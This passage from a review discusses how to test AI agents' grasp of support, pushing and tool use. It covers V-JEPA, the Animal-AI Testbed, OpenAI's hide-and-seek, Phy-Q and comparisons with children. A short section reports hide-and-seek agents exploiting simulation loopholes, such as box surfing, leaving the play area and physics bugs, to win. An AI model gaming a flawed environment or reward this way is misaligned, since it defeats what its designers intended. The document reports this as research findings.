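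Averaging surprise over a whole clip can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* found that the surprise of several V-JEPA models rose and fell in much the same way during the possible and impossible versions of a clip. The choice between the two versions then depends on a small difference that noise could easily reverse. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes measuring surprise only at the place and time of the impossible event. If a block hangs in the air, surprise should rise around the block just after it should have started falling. If surprise rises in the background instead, the model's correct answer is weak evidence that it understands support.

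Scores from other well-known tests bear on support only indirectly, or not at all:

- PLATO is a 2022 model that represents a scene as a set of separate objects. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, report that it passed tests of five concepts: solidity, persistence, continuity, unchanging properties and steady direction of motion. Solidity is part of the reason a table holds things up, but none of the tests asked whether something would fall.
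- IntPhys 2 covers the same concepts apart from steady direction of motion, so it leaves out support and gravity too. Most models score about 50% on *IntPhys 2*, while people are nearly perfect. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), a simple classifier that read the internal numbers of the newer V-JEPA 2 could tell its possible clips from impossible ones only about 58% of the time.
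- *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 57.8% on GRASP, but this is an average over eight properties. The original V-JEPA's average on GRASP was 66%, even though a smaller version of it scored 98% on support, so an average can hide a large difference.

### From predicting a fall to using support

A model that predicts an unsupported block will fall may still be unable to use that prediction to choose an action. Garrido and colleagues point out that V-JEPA predicts only as an observer and can't take an action into account. To get food down from a shelf, an agent has to compare what would happen if it pushed out different blocks, then choose the push that makes the food fall.

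Schulze Buschoff and colleagues directly tested the link between acting and judging. They trained copies of a vision-language model on different tasks with the same simulated towers. In one task, the model judged whether a tower was stable. In another, it estimated how far to move the top cube to centre it on the column. Some copies learned from reward, by trying 16 answers for each picture, and others learned from examples of correct answers. Both tasks depend on how far the top cube is off centre, so a model that understood the towers should have been able to switch between them.

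Training on one task mostly failed to carry over to the other. Copies trained to move the top cube earned almost the full 20 points of reward on new towers. When they had to judge stability instead, the copy trained on examples was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For the copy trained by reward, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues give two figures, 79% and 62%. Copies trained to judge stability earned 10.6 and 12.2 of the 20 points when they had to move the cube. Neither group could centre a cube that lay on the floor beside the tower, although this requires the same sideways calculation over larger distances.

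The model seemed to have the relevant knowledge. A simple classifier could read both the tower's stability and the cube's position from the model's internal activity, even before any of this training. After learning to move the cube, an older model in the study needed fewer training steps than an untrained copy to learn to judge stability. It had picked up something useful for both tasks but needed more practice to apply it to the new one. The world model with hidden weights similarly predicted the next step well but planned badly.

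The experiments leave open whether acting can teach support. In the main ones, the model gave one answer and received a number, and never saw a tower fall. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also tried a version in which the model saw the results of two earlier moves before making its own. It learned that task but didn't get better at the single-picture version. However, the model hadn't chosen those two earlier moves, whereas a child playing with blocks chooses each move, sees what falls and tries again.

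A tester would get stronger evidence of a link by using the same arrangements for judging and acting, and comparing where the agent's answers change. In the counterweight example, the agent would first watch blocks with different overhangs and show, by its answers or its surprise, which ones it expects to tip. It would then choose which of those blocks to drive onto, or which to unload to bring food down. An agent that uses one understanding of support for both tasks should change its prediction and its choice at about the same overhang, even if the blocks actually start to tip at a slightly different one.

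The tester could then let the agent nudge the counterweight and discover that it is heavy. The true limit moves from 0.65 to 0.8, and the agent's predictions and choices should both move towards 0.8 on the next trial, without further training. If only its predictions move, it has learned how weight affects a fall but can't yet use that to decide what to do.

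## Testing pushing, tools and walls

An agent can knock a block out from under a shelf to remove the food's support, but most pushing tasks are more direct. Something stands between the agent and the food, and the agent has to go round it, climb over it, move it, or use it to move something else. These tasks vary a lot in difficulty, and an agent may fail a hard one only because it lacks a skill that an easier one tests by itself.

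### Five tasks, from walls to tools

**Going round a wall** is the least demanding task. Psychologists call it a detour task and have given it to dingoes and other animals. The food is behind a barrier, and the animal has to move away from the food to reach it. When the barrier is transparent, failure is easy to recognise because the agent drives straight at the food and stays pressed against the wall. Crosby and colleagues put 45 detour tests in the Animal-AI Testbed. The best entry in the 2019 competition passed 14 of them, and the hand-coded program that steers towards food-coloured pixels passed none. An opaque barrier hides the food, so an agent that fails there may have forgotten about it. Running the same layout with both kinds of wall separates forgetting the food from failing to find a way round.

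An agent can take a detour without pushing anything, but if it does push the wall, it has to stop when nothing moves. A tester can measure this by counting the steps on which the agent drives forwards while its velocity stays near zero. A couple of dozen such steps in a 500-step trial could be a sensible check that the wall is fixed, but three hundred would be too many for that.

**Climbing a ramp** is harder because the agent has to connect a slope on the floor with food above it. An agent that fails may drive into the ramp's side or its tall end, or circle below the food. An agent can also succeed without knowing where a ramp leads. The developer of the winning competition entry gave it a small reward during training for moving upwards, which made it seek out ramps whether or not it understood that they led to food. A tester could check for this by adding a ramp that leads nowhere and leaving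 the food on the ground.

**Pushing a block out of the way** allows mistakes that the agent can't undo. A block with one side flat against a wall can still slide along it if the agent pushes on the block's end. In a corner, the agent can reach only the two sides that face away from the walls, so every push presses the block further in, and an agent that can't grip can't get it out. The mistake is the push that sent the block into the corner. The tester should look for it in the recording, since it may come long before the agent gets stuck.

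**Pushing one object with another** requires more force and better aim. On a level floor, the agent has to overcome the friction on both objects. Suppose again that a light block needs a push of 1 unit to start moving and a heavy block needs 2. An agent that pushes with 2.5 units can move either block alone, but if the heavy block is right behind the light one, the pair needs 3 units and neither moves. Aim matters because a push to one side of a block's centre of mass turns the block as well as moving it, and a ball of food in front of the block then tends to roll off to the side. Agents typically fail by losing the food round the side of the block or by abandoning the block and driving straight at the food.

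**Choosing the right tool** requires all of this, plus a prediction about objects the agent hasn't moved yet. An agent that picks the wrong block gets the same final score as one that picks the right block but uses it badly, so the tester needs to log which block the agent goes to first and include trials with only the correct block. An agent that fails those trials has trouble using the tool, whether or not it can choose the right one.

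### GIBSONA, a battery of affordance tests

Working through tasks in order of difficulty is most useful when each task has many versions. *General interaction battery: Simple object navigation and affordances* (Rutar, Markelius and colleagues, 2025) presents GIBSONA, a set of tasks built in the Animal-AI Environment and apparently named after James J. Gibson. It contains the more than 5,000 affordance tasks in the Animal-AI library.

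The project behind it breaks a capability, such as understanding affordances, into skills. Each skill has its own tests, and a program generates many versions of each that differ only in surface features. The developers also trained reinforcement-learning agents in the arena. They wanted to use an agent's pattern of results across the whole battery to judge whether it has a capability, since a single score can't show this.

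Suppose an agent clears a block from a gap in 90% of trials, whatever the wall colour, but fails whenever the block is near a corner. It probably can push the block but doesn't plan where it will end up.

Testing in an arena also matters because, as Rutar and colleagues point out, a system can learn a good deal about how objects are used from text and pictures without handling any. Such a system might correctly label a box "pushable" but misjudge whether a particular body can push it.

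### The trap tube, move by move

In the trap-tube task, an animal has to get food out of a tube that has a trap partway along, and the food falls into the trap if the animal moves it the wrong way. The Testbed's version for agents replaces the trap with a "death zone", a translucent red region. An agent that touches it loses 1 point and the episode ends. Voudouris and colleagues describe a task with two blocks, where pushing the right-hand one would knock the food into the zone and pushing the left-hand one would not.

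A simple layout with this property has two side-by-side lanes with a block in each. The food is a ball just beyond the lanes, midway between them, and the red zone covers the ground ahead of the ball and to its left. If the agent pushes the right-hand block forwards, the block's inner corner hits the right side of the ball. The ball then rolls ahead and to the left into the red zone, where the agent can't touch it without ending the episode.

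If the agent pushes the left-hand block instead, the ball rolls ahead and to the right, onto open floor. The agent then backs out of the lane, drives round and collects the ball. To choose correctly before touching anything, the agent must predict that the ball will roll away from whichever block hits it, and compare where the ball would end up in each case.

In this layout, the correct block is the one nearer the red zone. An agent that has only learned to keep away from red will tend to choose the other block and lose the food. But after a few hundred such trials, an agent could learn to push the block on the same side as the red and pass without predicting anything. Mirroring the layout wouldn't expose this rule, because it would work there too.

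A better check makes the zone harmless. The tester adds a low wall between the food and the zone, so that the ball will stop against the wall within easy reach, and moves the left-hand block to the end of a long corridor. Either block now frees the food, but the right-hand one is much quicker to reach. An agent that predicts the ball's path should switch to the right-hand block, while an agent with the rule about red will still take the long way to the left.

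### Pulling food with a U-shaped block

Many animals can pull in a string to get food tied to its far end. The agent in Animal-AI cannot pull, so its version of the task uses a tool. The food lies inside a death zone, and the agent can choose among several blocks. According to Voudouris and colleagues, only the U-shaped block can bring the food out.

It may not be obvious how a ball that can only push things is able to pull. Imagine the block on the floor with its opening to the left. Its far arm lies inside the zone, behind the food. Its near arm lies outside the zone, on the agent's side, with a space between it and the zone's edge. Only the agent sets off the penalty, so the block can lie across the edge safely. The moves are then as follows:

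1. The agent drives round to the open side of the block, staying clear of the zone.
2. It enters the space between the near arm and the zone, and turns to face the food.
3. It drives backwards. This presses it against the near arm, and because the block is rigid, the far arm moves too and sweeps the food along.
4. When the food has left the zone, the agent drives forwards and touches it.

The agent moves the food towards itself by pushing the tool away from the food. A straight block can't do this, because pushing it from outside would only send the food deeper into the zone. An L-shaped block has an arm that could go behind the food, but it has no surface outside the zone for the agent to press against while backing away.

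The task becomes much harder if the U-shaped block isn't already around the food. The agent then has to slide the block in from the side, and it can push only on the part outside the zone. This push is off-centre, so it tends to turn the block, and the far arm may knock the food away.

The failures are fairly easy to tell apart. An agent that drives into the zone has ignored the penalty. One that pushes the food further in with a straight block knows that blocks move food, but hasn't worked out which direction to move it. One that goes to the U-shaped block and pushes it from the outside may have learned only to associate this shape with food. To test for that habit, the experimenter can add trials in which the food sits at the end of a slot too narrow for the U-shaped block, so only a long straight block can push it out.

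Agents did very badly on tasks like these in the 2019 competition. Crosby and colleagues included 126 tool-use tests, which also drew on experiments where apes moved boxes to reach a banana. The best agent passed 12 (9.5%), and the hand-coded program passed one. An agent that reliably pushed one of the two blocks in a trap-tube trial would pick the right one half the time by luck, so most agents probably failed before they got as far as choosing a tool.

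### Tool use that nobody rewarded

The agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment became skilled at using objects without any reward for touching them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how two teams of agents played the game and were rewarded for hiding and finding. Most earlier studies had made tool use itself the goal, as Quanta Magazine noted.

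Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps, among randomly placed walls and rooms that couldn't move. An agent could move, turn, grab the nearest object, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At every step after that, each hider gained 1 point if the seekers couldn't see any hider and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers got the reverse.

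Both teams learned by playing against each other over hundreds of millions of games. Whenever one team found a working strategy, the other had a reason to counter it, so the game kept getting harder without anyone designing new levels.

| Games played, roughly | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders move boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside |
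| 100 million | Seekers bring a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The riding trick, which they call box surfing, works only because these agents, unlike people, can propel themselves without touching the ground. The agents found other loopholes too. Some hiders held boxes as shields and ran out of the play area, and some agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics simulation.

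Surfing on a box would not work under real physics, but it worked in the simulation, which was the only world the seekers had experienced. The hiders had locked the ramps to make them useless, but the seekers could still climb a locked ramp, so they brought a box to it instead of moving the ramp.

A simpler version of the game resembles the two-box trial in reverse. The hiders start with two boxes and access to a room that has one or two doors. They learned to push the boxes into the doorways and lock them. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get over the wall. The hiders couldn't lock the ramp in this version, so they responded by pulling it into the room before closing the doors. In some games, one hider fetched the ramp while the other took a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate.

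More varied training led the agents to more strategies. With random rooms, they went through all six. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, the agents reached only four, and with just one agent on each side they reached two. In the open space, these hiders carried boxes around as shields and never used them to build a shelter.

Reward was a poor measure of what the agents had learned. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to do so. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked at each stage. However, the distance a box moved doesn't show where it went or why.

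### Did the skills carry over?

To test what the agents had learned that might help them elsewhere, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and controls. They replaced the weights in the final layer of each trained network with random numbers and trained the network further on the new task. For comparison, they trained some networks from scratch and others that had first been trained with "curiosity", a reward for reaching situations they had rarely been in before.

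| Task | What the agent has to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move behind walls, then tell how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
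| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as training from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

In the counting task, unlike in the others, the trained network stayed fixed, and a small new classifier learned to read the answer from the network's memory.

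The hiders had spent millions of games building shelters around themselves, but surprisingly, this gave them no advantage in the shelter construction test, where they had to build one around something else. OpenAI wrote that the agents could clearly move objects precisely when they built shelters in the game, but couldn't use this skill in other contexts after only a little training.

Baker and colleagues also tested copies of the agents from each of the six stages. On the two building tasks, agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as agents that had also learned to use boxes and ramps, so experience with boxes probably wasn't what helped with the blueprint task. Memory did improve, with agents from the last stage doing 20% better on the lock-and-return task than agents from the first.

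Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks had not separated the skill of moving a box accurately from everything else they learned about the game. If so, a new task could reuse the network's way of encoding a scene, but not its way of handling objects. The test method may also have contributed, because replacing the final layer removes part of what turns the network's internal state into movements. An agent could therefore lose some of its skill before the new task began.

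The agents coped better with changes within the game. They had trained with two ramps, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually when there were three or four.

### Solving tool puzzles in a few attempts

People need far less practice. *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) introduces the Virtual Tools game, a set of 2D puzzles. The player has to get a red object into a green area by placing one of three oddly shaped tools anywhere that isn't blocked or forbidden. Gravity then switches on, and the player can only watch. If the attempt fails, the scene resets and the player can try again.

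In the main experiment, 94 people each played 14 levels. On average, they solved 81% of the levels and made about 4.5 attempts at each. Everyone solved the easiest level, and 31% solved the hardest. In one level, a participant realised on the second attempt that a seesaw needed support before a ball could roll across it, and then tried different ways of propping it up.

In six pairs of levels, the two versions looked nearly the same but differed in a small detail of the objects or the goal. People needed a different number of attempts for the two versions in every pair, and in four pairs their first moves also differed. They were evidently responding to how the scene would work, not just to its overall appearance.

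Allen and colleagues explain this speed with a model that samples, simulates and updates. It begins by considering only placements above or below an object that can move, since a tool that touches nothing does nothing. It then runs each idea four times through a physics engine with some randomness in the collisions. An idea scores well if it brings the red object much closer to the goal than doing nothing would:

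score = 1 − (average closest distance with the tool) / (closest distance without it)

If the ball gets no closer than 4 units to the goal without a tool, and four simulated runs bring it within 0, 1, 1 and 2 units, the average is 1 and the score is 0.75. The model tries an idea in the game when its score is high enough. If it has considered five ideas and none qualifies, it tries the best so far. It then shifts its search towards whatever worked best, in simulation or in the game. The model averaged 4.2 attempts per level, close to the human figure, and the levels that were hard for people tended to be hard for it too.

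Removing any one of the model's three parts made it a worse match for people. Allen and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning agent with a 2015 design on 4,500 randomly generated levels and let it adjust during the test as the model did. Despite this training, it solved new levels at a rate barely above chance.

The comparison with hide-and-seek is unfair because adults bring decades of experience with objects and the model's designers gave it a physics engine, so neither had to learn how things fall and collide. The players also didn't have to steer anything. The game does show how useful such knowledge is once a learner has it in a form it can apply to a new goal.

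The game provides little evidence about the understanding of weight. A version of Allen and colleagues' model that learned the objects' densities and friction from what it saw matched people no better than a version that didn't. They suggest that more precise knowledge helped little in these levels, and expect people to revise their beliefs when an object turns out to be unusually heavy or glued down.

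### Is skilled pushing a concept of pushing?

The hide-and-seek agents arguably had something like a concept. They used boxes as walls, shields and vehicles, and they distinguished objects they could move from objects they could only climb. When Baker and colleagues changed the rules so that the hiders had to protect food, the hiders learned to push the frozen seekers into a corner and fence them in with long boxes. In one variant, they held a long box and pushed the seekers with it.

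But Baker and colleagues trained new agents for these variants, so the results show that the same training method can produce many uses for a box, but not that one agent can find a new use for what it already knows. An agent must do this to count as using a property for a new goal on the ladder of evidence. The building tasks came closest to testing this, and the agents' long experience with boxes made little difference there.

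The game also made parts of the problem easier. Each agent received the position, velocity and size of every object in view as separate numbers, so it never had to pick a box out of an image. Because the agents could grab objects, pulling was as easy as pushing. They could drag a box back out of a corner, so they had less need to plan ahead than the agent in Animal-AI.

On this evidence, the agents had a large and flexible set of skills for one game, but probably not a concept of pushing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent could know which things move and still need a lot of retraining to build for a different reward. Experiments with people suggest another way to look for such knowledge. Rutar and colleagues describe one in which people pressed a left or right button to report whether a pictured object was upright. They were faster when the object's handle was on the same side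 as the correct button, even though the handle was irrelevant to the question. A researcher could similarly check whether an agent's network encodes which objects will move during a task that involves no pushing.

A test inside the game would avoid the problem of retraining. During the preparation phase, one ordinary-looking box would be stuck to the floor, although nobody has locked it. A hider that understands what it is doing with boxes should give up after one or two failed attempts to move it, and build its shelter from the other boxes or around the stuck one. A hider with only a building routine would keep trying to move the box, or leave a gap where it should have gone.

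## Training agents and testing them on unseen tasks

The hide-and-seek agents had trouble with new building tasks, which suggests that the meaning of a score depends on how much the test differs from the training. Before training starts, experimenters need to decide how much the two will differ.

### How different the test should be

After an agent has trained on the two-block trial, a tester can change where the objects are, what they are, or what the agent has to do with them.

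| What is new in the test | Example | How an agent could pass without understanding weight |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | The gaps, blocks and food are in new places | It has a habit that works for these two blocks |
| Objects | Two cylinders plug the gaps | It leaves any gap where the plug doesn't slide |
| The kind of problem | The agent needs the heavier block to stop a rolling ball | It gets lucky, or something in training rewarded a similar choice |

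A new kind of problem gives the strongest evidence, but a test can differ too much from the training to be informative. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, point out that it would make no sense to ask a face-recognition system to sort dogs from cats. Similarly, an agent that has never encountered a ramp may fail to push a block up one for reasons unrelated to weight. The best test combines familiar objects and physics in a new way.

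### Phy-Q: same rule, new layout

In *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence*, Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021) built this kind of test from a copy of the video game Angry Birds. The player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs standing among blocks of wood, ice and stone, and passes a level by destroying every pig. A planning aid helps with the bird's path, so a player with the right idea doesn't need very precise aim.

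Xue and colleagues designed 75 level templates by hand and grouped them into 15 scenarios, each with its own physical rule. In the rolling scenario, for example, the player has to roll something round into the pig. A program then made 100 levels from each template by moving the objects and adding irrelevant ones. This allows two tests, with names taken from the AI researcher François Chollet:

- **Local generalisation:** the agent trains on 80 levels from a template and then plays the other 20. Only the positions and the clutter are new.
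- **Broad generalisation:** the agent trains on some of a scenario's templates and then plays levels from the others. The layout is new, but the same rule solves it.

PHYRE, a set of 2D puzzles from Meta AI, also tests agents on unfamiliar templates. But a PHYRE test puzzle may need a rule that none of the training puzzles used, whereas Phy-Q's training always covers the rule. A low PHYRE score may therefore only mean that the puzzles were badly divided between training and testing.

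Xue and colleagues tested four reinforcement-learning agents. Two received a list of the objects' outlines and colours, and two received screenshots. For comparison, they ran four hand-coded programs from an annual Angry Birds competition, including three former champions.

| Agent | Levels passed, local test | Levels passed, broad test |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agents with object lists | About 33% | 12% and 14% |
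| Learning agents with screenshots | About 24% | 9% and 10% |
| Three former champions, hand-coded | 14% to 15% | Almost double the learning agents' rate |

The learning agents did much better than the champions when only positions changed, but worse than all four hand-coded programs when the layout changed. The fourth program, Pig Shooter, just fires at the pigs, which is enough for the two easiest scenarios. Those scenarios explain part of the hand-coded programs' lead. Without them, the two best programs passed only 10% and 11% of the levels.

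The overall Phy-Q score leaves out the two easy scenarios. For each of the other 13, it takes the gap between the agent's pass rate and the average human pass rate, and divides it by the standard deviation of the human rates, a measure of how much people differ from each other. If *Z* is the average of these 13 numbers, the score is

100 + 100 × *Z* / |*Z* of a random player|

An average person therefore scores 100 and a random player 0. The best program, Bambirds, scored 14, and two of the learning agents scored higher than one of the former champions, which scored 7. The human volunteers, who were not experienced players, needed an average of 1.86 attempts per level and passed nearly all the levels within five attempts.

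The low broad scores are decent evidence that the learning agents had not learned the rules. But their training was short, apparently no more than about 1,600 plays per template in the local test, so the scores may not show what the same methods could do with more practice.

One scenario is about relative weight. According to the template list that Xue and colleagues published, the agent trains on two layouts where the correct block has to fall on the pig and one where the agent has to roll the smaller, lighter of two balls. In one test layout, it again has to roll the smaller, lighter ball, so it could succeed with a rule about size. In the other, it has to slide a brown block off an edge and onto the pig, which better tests whether it has learned about weight.

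In both cases, though, the agent can judge a block's weight from its size and material, and never has to push it to find out. A pass would show that an agent can use a familiar cue in a new layout. People found this scenario hard too. They passed it within five attempts less often than any other scenario, although they spent an average amount of time thinking. Xue and colleagues suspect that some of them acted on their first idea.

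### Training in stages

An agent that learns from reward needs some early successes to learn from. If the food is behind a heavy block at the top of a ramp, an untrained agent will almost never reach it by accident. A common remedy is a curriculum, a series of training tasks that begins with easy ones. Animal trainers do much the same when they reward a rat first for approaching a lever and only later for pressing it.

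Voudouris and colleagues measured the effect of a curriculum in the Animal-AI arena with a button that makes food appear when the agent drives into it. Walls enclose the button on three sides, so the agent has to come at it from the front. In the final task, the agent starts at a random place. The curriculum led up to this in five stages of 400,000 steps each:

1. The agent starts directly in front of the button, where it is likely to bump into it.
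2. It starts a few units further away.
3. It starts in the middle of the arena.
4. It starts at a random point along a line across the middle.
5. It starts anywhere.

Each stage also included the earlier ones, so the agent kept practising them. Other agents trained for the same two million steps on the final task alone.

Voudouris and colleagues trained two kinds of agent this way. Dreamer-v3 learns a world model and practises inside it. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used model-free method that improves a policy in small steps. Tests over 100 episodes showed that Dreamer-v3 had learned the task with or without the curriculum, but did significantly better with it. PPO never learned to press the button without the curriculum. With it, PPO solved the task from some starting positions, but its overall results were still no better than chance.

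This is modest evidence for curricula, because each agent seems to have been trained only once in each condition. The 100 episodes show that one copy of Dreamer-v3 was better than the other, but two copies trained the same way can also differ.

A curriculum for testing mass could start with a light block in an open arena, then put it in a gap, then add a heavy block in a second gap. If the test is to stop a ball with the heavy block, the tester has to keep that task out of every training stage.

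### The Animal-AI Testbed and the 2019 competition

The Animal-AI Testbed has 300 tasks, with 30 in each of its ten levels. Each task has three versions, which differ in details such as the starting position or the size of the food.

| Level | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Food Retrieval | Reach food in an open arena |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the best of several rewards in view |
| 3. Static Obstacles | Get round, over or through walls, ramps and tunnels |
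| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching penalty zones |
| 5. Spatial Reasoning and Support | Work out where hidden food must be, or get food down from a perch |
| 6. Generalisation | Solve earlier kinds of task with changed colours and shapes |
| 7. Internal Modelling | Solve earlier kinds of task while the view goes dark at times |
| 8. Object Permanence and Working Memory | Find food that has moved out of sight |
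| 9. Numerosity and Advanced Preferences | Choose the larger amount of food, sometimes after it is hidden |
| 10. Causal Reasoning | Use blocks and boxes to get food that is otherwise out of reach |

Support appears in Level 5, pushing mainly in Levels 5 and 10, and walls and ramps in Level 3. None of the ten levels is about weight, so even a perfect score would not show whether an agent can tell a light block from a heavy one.

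In the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, 60 teams spent four months training agents. Crosby and colleagues gave them the arena and all its objects and let them build any training tasks they liked, but kept the test tasks secret. A team that submitted an agent to the private test server learned only how many tests the agent had passed. The team could use that number to choose between versions of its agent, but could not train on the tests.

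Most teams used reinforcement learning with neural networks. Denys Makoviichuk trained the winning agent, Trrrrr, using a version of PPO with a memory. Makoviichuk built some training arenas, trained the agent, observed it in a separate set of home-made tests, and then changed the arenas or the rewards to correct its mistakes. Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps. The runner-up, ironbar, also used a modified PPO and its own curriculum, and trained for 20 million steps.

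Even the best agents rarely solved all three versions of a task, except in simple mazes and the introductory tasks. The best score in any category was 88%, in Y-shaped mazes, where the hand-coded program that steers towards food-coloured pixels got 73%. That program passed about 28% of all 900 tests, so an agent's score has to be well above that to be evidence of more than driving towards food.

### Dreamer-v3 and PPO on the Testbed

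The organisers have since published all 900 tests, so agents can now train on them. Voudouris and colleagues deliberately trained Dreamer-v3 and PPO on one version of each of the 300 tasks, then tested them on all three versions. A third of the test tasks were therefore identical to training tasks, and the rest differed from them only slightly. This test is close to local generalisation, and much easier in principle than what the 2019 teams faced.

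The curriculum began with Level 1 and added a level every two million steps. After the tenth stage, the agents trained for another five million steps on all 300 tasks, for a total of 25 million. The table compares these agents with the top two competition entries. "Odds" means passes divided by failures, and each agent's odds are compared with those of an agent that acts at random.

| Agent | Training | Place out of 64 | Odds of passing, relative to random |
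|---|---|---|---|
| Trrrrr | 70 million steps on its own arenas | 1st | About 20 times |
| ironbar | 20 million steps on its own arenas | 2nd | About 20 times |
| Dreamer-v3 | 25 million steps, including Testbed tasks | 25th | 6.5 times |
| Hand-coded agent | None | 27th | 6.2 times |
| Random agent | None | 60th | 1 |
| PPO | 25 million steps, including Testbed tasks | 61st | 0.6 times (no significant difference) |

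The last four did not enter the competition, so they are placed where their scores would have put them. The hand-coded agent differs from the pixel-counting program of 2019. It finds objects by sending out 45 rays, and when it gets stuck it turns left or right at random while moving forwards.

Dreamer-v3 did barely better than this simple program, even though it had been trained on the test tasks. It beat the random agent on Food Retrieval, Preferences, Generalisation and Internal Modelling, but not on the levels with support, pushing or static obstacles.

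The gap between these agents and the 2019 winners probably has more to do with the design of the training than with the number of steps or the basic method. The 2019 developers could change arenas and rewards when their agents developed bad habits, whereas Dreamer-v3 and PPO followed a fixed plan. The number of steps can't explain the gap, because ironbar trained for fewer steps than either Dreamer-v3 or PPO and had never seen the Testbed. The basic method can't explain it either, since both winners also used PPO. The winners did see slightly sharper images, 84 pixels across instead of 64.

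The fixed training plan also gave agents little practice at pushing. The Level 10 tasks appeared only in the last seven million steps, which were spread over 300 arenas. Each arena therefore got about 23,000 steps on average, compared with roughly 210,000 for each Level 1 arena. If an episode lasts a few hundred steps, an agent had fewer than about a hundred attempts at each tool problem, and most of these would have ended without reward. Voudouris and colleagues say that more training and better curricula could raise the scores, and suggest trying a curriculum that adapts to the agent.

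An early 2025 revision of the Testbed paper still described the Testbed as a worthy challenge for the best reinforcement-learning agents. Researchers have also tried language models on some of its tasks. Dreamer-v3 dates from 2023 and AI has advanced a lot since, so Dreamer-v3's rank is weak evidence of how well an agent built in 2026 would do.

### Children in the same arena

To find out whether people can solve these tasks, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of them, four from each level, into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. The children played at home. They first watched a two-minute video about the rules, then practised with the arrow keys in tutorial rounds, which they could repeat as often as they liked. In the test, they played the levels in order.

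Of the 107 children who provided some data, 59 finished all 40 tasks. The main analysis excluded seven of these because they failed too many of the easiest tasks, in some cases perhaps because the game had crashed. This left 52 children, and the same rule left 30 agents from the competition entries. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. At least six children solved each task.

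The next table covers the levels most relevant to walls, support and pushing, with Level 1 for comparison. The second column gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent scored higher than a randomly chosen child, counting a tie as half, so 50% means the groups did equally well. The other columns give the two best agents' percentiles among the children. An agent at the 33rd percentile, for example, did about as well as a child who beat a third of the others.

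| Level | Chance that an agent beat a child | ironbar's percentile | Trrrrr's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Food Retrieval | 35% | 97th | 46th |
| 3. Static Obstacles | 3% | 12th | 4th |
| 5. Spatial Reasoning and Support | 13% | 33rd | 48th |
| 6. Generalisation | 10% | 1st | 18th |
| 10. Causal Reasoning | 25% | 32nd | 21st |

In Level 1, the difference between children and agents was small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap in the study was in Level 3, which needs no pushing. When food lay behind a transparent wall, both top agents drove into the wall and kept driving forward. On the two ramp tasks, ironbar succeeded and Trrrrr failed, even though Trrrrr had been given extra reward for moving upwards during training. In a later task that required searching for hidden food, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead.

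The task most relevant to support, in Level 5, requires the player to push a box to knock food off a post. Neither of the top agents did well on it, nor did the average child. The agents' respectable percentiles in Level 5 come mostly from mazes, where both passed two tasks that the average child only just passed or narrowly failed.

The gap in Level 10 looks smaller mainly because the children did badly too. Two of its four tasks required the player to pull food out of a penalty zone with a hook-shaped block, and on these the top agents did about as poorly as the average child. The other two required the player to push blocks to get food that was out of reach. The average child did poorly on these as well, and the agents did worse.

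Babies can pull in a toy on a string at about ten months, so the children can't have struggled with the hooks because they didn't understand pulling. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* suggests that the game itself made the task hard. The hook is so large that the player can't see the whole scene at once, and the player has to reverse into the handle or turn away from the food to push it.

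Two tasks in Level 6 show how narrow an agent's skill can be. In both, the player has to get round a Y-shaped fence to reach food. In one, the player starts inside the Y and the food is at its point, and in the other, these positions are swapped. Trrrrr did well on one version and very poorly on the other, so its skill did not transfer even when only the positions changed.

### Is the comparison fair?

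The children had several advantages over the agents. Even the youngest had spent six years pushing, dropping and climbing on things, while an agent's network starts with random numbers and has to learn even that walls are solid. The children also had twice as long for each task, because five adults in a pilot study, who were still learning the controls, couldn't finish several tasks within the agents' time limit. Unlike the agents, the children could learn from one level to the next, and nobody was there to check whether a parent or older sibling helped them.

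The agents, however, had far more practice in the arena than the children. At 500 steps an episode, ironbar's 20 million steps would make 40,000 episodes and Trrrrr's 70 million would make 140,000, while a child had a few tutorial rounds. The agents also reacted faster and received their own velocity as numbers. That may be why the two top agents did well in Level 7, where the view goes dark at times and a child has to read the speed from a display.

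Real-world experience can't fully explain the children's scores. Children who often played joystick games had a different pattern of scores from the others, so the test partly measured skill at video games. If real-world experience alone explained the scores, ten-year-olds should also have beaten six-year-olds, but the study found no clear difference between the age groups. However, each group had only 7 to 16 children, and six-year-olds may already know all the physics these tasks need.

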